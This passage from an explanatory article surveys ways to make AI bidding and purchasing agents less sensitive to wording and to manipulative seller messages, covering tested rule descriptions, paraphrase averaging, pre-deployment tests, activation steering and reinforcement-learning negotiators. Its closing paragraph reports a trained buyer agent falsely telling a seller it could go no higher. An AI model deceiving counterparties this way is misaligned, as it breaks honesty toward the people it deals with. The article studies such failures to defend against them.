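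Telling the model to ignore an influence has had mixed results. Warnings about anchoring only partly protected most of Takenami and colleagues' buyers, and telling the model to ignore position had little effect in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. Cherep and colleagues had much more success when they told the agent that the user distrusted expert recommendations, perhaps because this conveyed what the user wanted as well as what to avoid.

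### One tested description of the rules

If a model has to bid, the platform can at least show every bidder the same tested explanation. When Zhu and colleagues explained that the bid decides whether a bidder wins but not what it pays, the four older models' average absolute error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. A version that also explained the winning and losing cases reduced it to $1.29. In school choice, telling pupils that a rejection only sends them to their next choice cut the share of misordered pairs from 4.2% to 0.2%.

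Adding explanation to a prompt can make models' decisions worse. When Zhu and colleagues asked models acting as pupils to consider where they would apply next if their first-choice school rejected them, the share of misordered pairs rose to 7.8%. Asking models acting as bidders to predict their rivals' behaviour increased the average bidding error by 76 cents. Both prompts directed the models' attention to things that don't affect the best action.

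A fixed text also protects bidders only if whoever writes it doesn't gain from their mistakes. An auction house that earns more when bidders overbid shouldn't be the only one to approve the wording. Alternatively, the bidder's software could replace the supplied description with its own explanation of the same rule. Like the formula, this would require a reliable label for the rule.

### Averaging over several wordings

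A bidder's software can ask the model for the same bid in several wordings and submit the average of its answers. Suppose five paraphrases lead Dana's agent to bid $24, $29, $30, $31 and $36. The average is $30, so averaging removes the error, while picking one of the five at random would cost her about 18 cents per auction. If the five bids were $21, $26, $27, $28 and $33, the average would be $27, and she would still lose 10 cents.

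Averaging bids across differently worded versions of a prompt works when a model's errors go in both directions. It would probably help Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose overbids and underbids largely cancelled out, but it would not help GPT-4o, which nearly always bid too low. Repeating one prompt wouldn't have the same effect, because the older models often gave identical answers to identical prompts. Averaging also can't remove the influence of a seller's sentence that appears in every version. Published tests of this method in auctions or purchasing are hard to find.

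### Testing before deployment

A developer can measure how sensitive an agent is to wording before letting it spend money, but the test has to include the kinds of instructions users will write. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested when purchasing agents should buy without asking, using five prompts that ranged from cautious to permissive. In the difficult cases, product reviews disagreed about a feature the user wanted or didn't mention it. Under the cautious prompts, the models almost always declined to buy without asking. As the prompts gave them more autonomy, the share of these cases in which they held back fell from 100% to 60% for fashion and from 98% to 59% for hotels. A test with only a cautious prompt would have made the models look equally safe. The more permissive prompts did authorise the agent to do more, so users may want some of this change, though presumably not purchases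 based on conflicting evidence.

Buecheler and colleagues have released their product pairs, prompts and code, so a developer can estimate the monetary effect of the same seller messages on a new model. They also cite a finding that manipulative web text works better when its wording overlaps with the user's request. This is a reason to include messages that echo the user's words in the test, and to avoid revealing the request to sellers.

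Tests of a safeguard can mislead if anything else changes at the same time. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a hotel-booking experiment whose first version gave the unguarded seller a different interface, which let it offer only one bundle that the buyer had to accept or reject as a whole. A difference in the results could have come from the interface instead of the guardrails. The repeat kept the format and the method of choosing the same in every condition, and varied only whether the guardrails blocked information and enforced rules of conduct.

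### Changing the model

The remaining approach is to make the model itself less sensitive. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two-option choices in moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal cases and conflicts between personal roles. They rewrote each case without changing its facts, by emphasising certain values, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, or making an option more vivid. They measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's choice changed.

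Their method, VALIGN, changes the model's internal state while it reads the question and involves no retraining. It starts by asking the model which values guide its decisions and extracting from its internal state a direction *w* that represents the answer. It then compares the internal states for framed and unframed cases and finds the four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which time pressure and vividness move them most. When the model faces a new case, VALIGN adds an instruction to rely on its core values and changes the internal state *h* to

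*h*′ = *h* + α*w* − Σᵢ [(*h* + α*w*) · *v*ᵢ] *v*ᵢ

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula pushes the state towards the model's stated values and then removes whatever lies along the four framing directions.

| Model | Flip rate before | With VALIGN | With an instruction to be objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
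| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 53.1% |

VALIGN reduced the flip rate for all three models, though only slightly for Mistral. Asking the models to be objective or to reason first raised it sharply. Two unrelated coin tosses would produce a flip rate of about 50%, so the instruction may have made these small models' answers nearly arbitrary instead of more responsive to framing.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to framing. Paraphrases that kept the same emphasis had already flipped 18% to 23% of Llama's choices. If VALIGN also made the model steadier under paraphrases, some of what it removed was general instability.

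Hwang and colleagues did not test their method on auctions or purchases, where it would be harder to apply. Their rewritten cases contain the same facts, so removing the influence of the wording loses no information. But a sentence in a product listing can contain both a guarantee and a sales pitch, and suppressing the pitch might also suppress the guarantee. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, so only the provider could apply it for customers who use a commercial model through the provider's service.

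A model can instead be trained to earn more. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer with rewards calculated by a program from the final deal. In one transcript, the seller's cost was $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56. The trained buyer opened with a low offer, conceded slowly and settled at $30, less than the untrained baseline paid. A buyer trained this way might learn to resist the tactics it met in training, but the reward doesn't require it to respond the same way to equivalent wordings, so new wordings could still affect it.

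In the same transcript, the buyer told the seller "I can go no higher" at $30, although it had $26 left in its budget. Training for payoff can make an agent harder to exploit, but it can also teach the agent to exploit others through what it writes.
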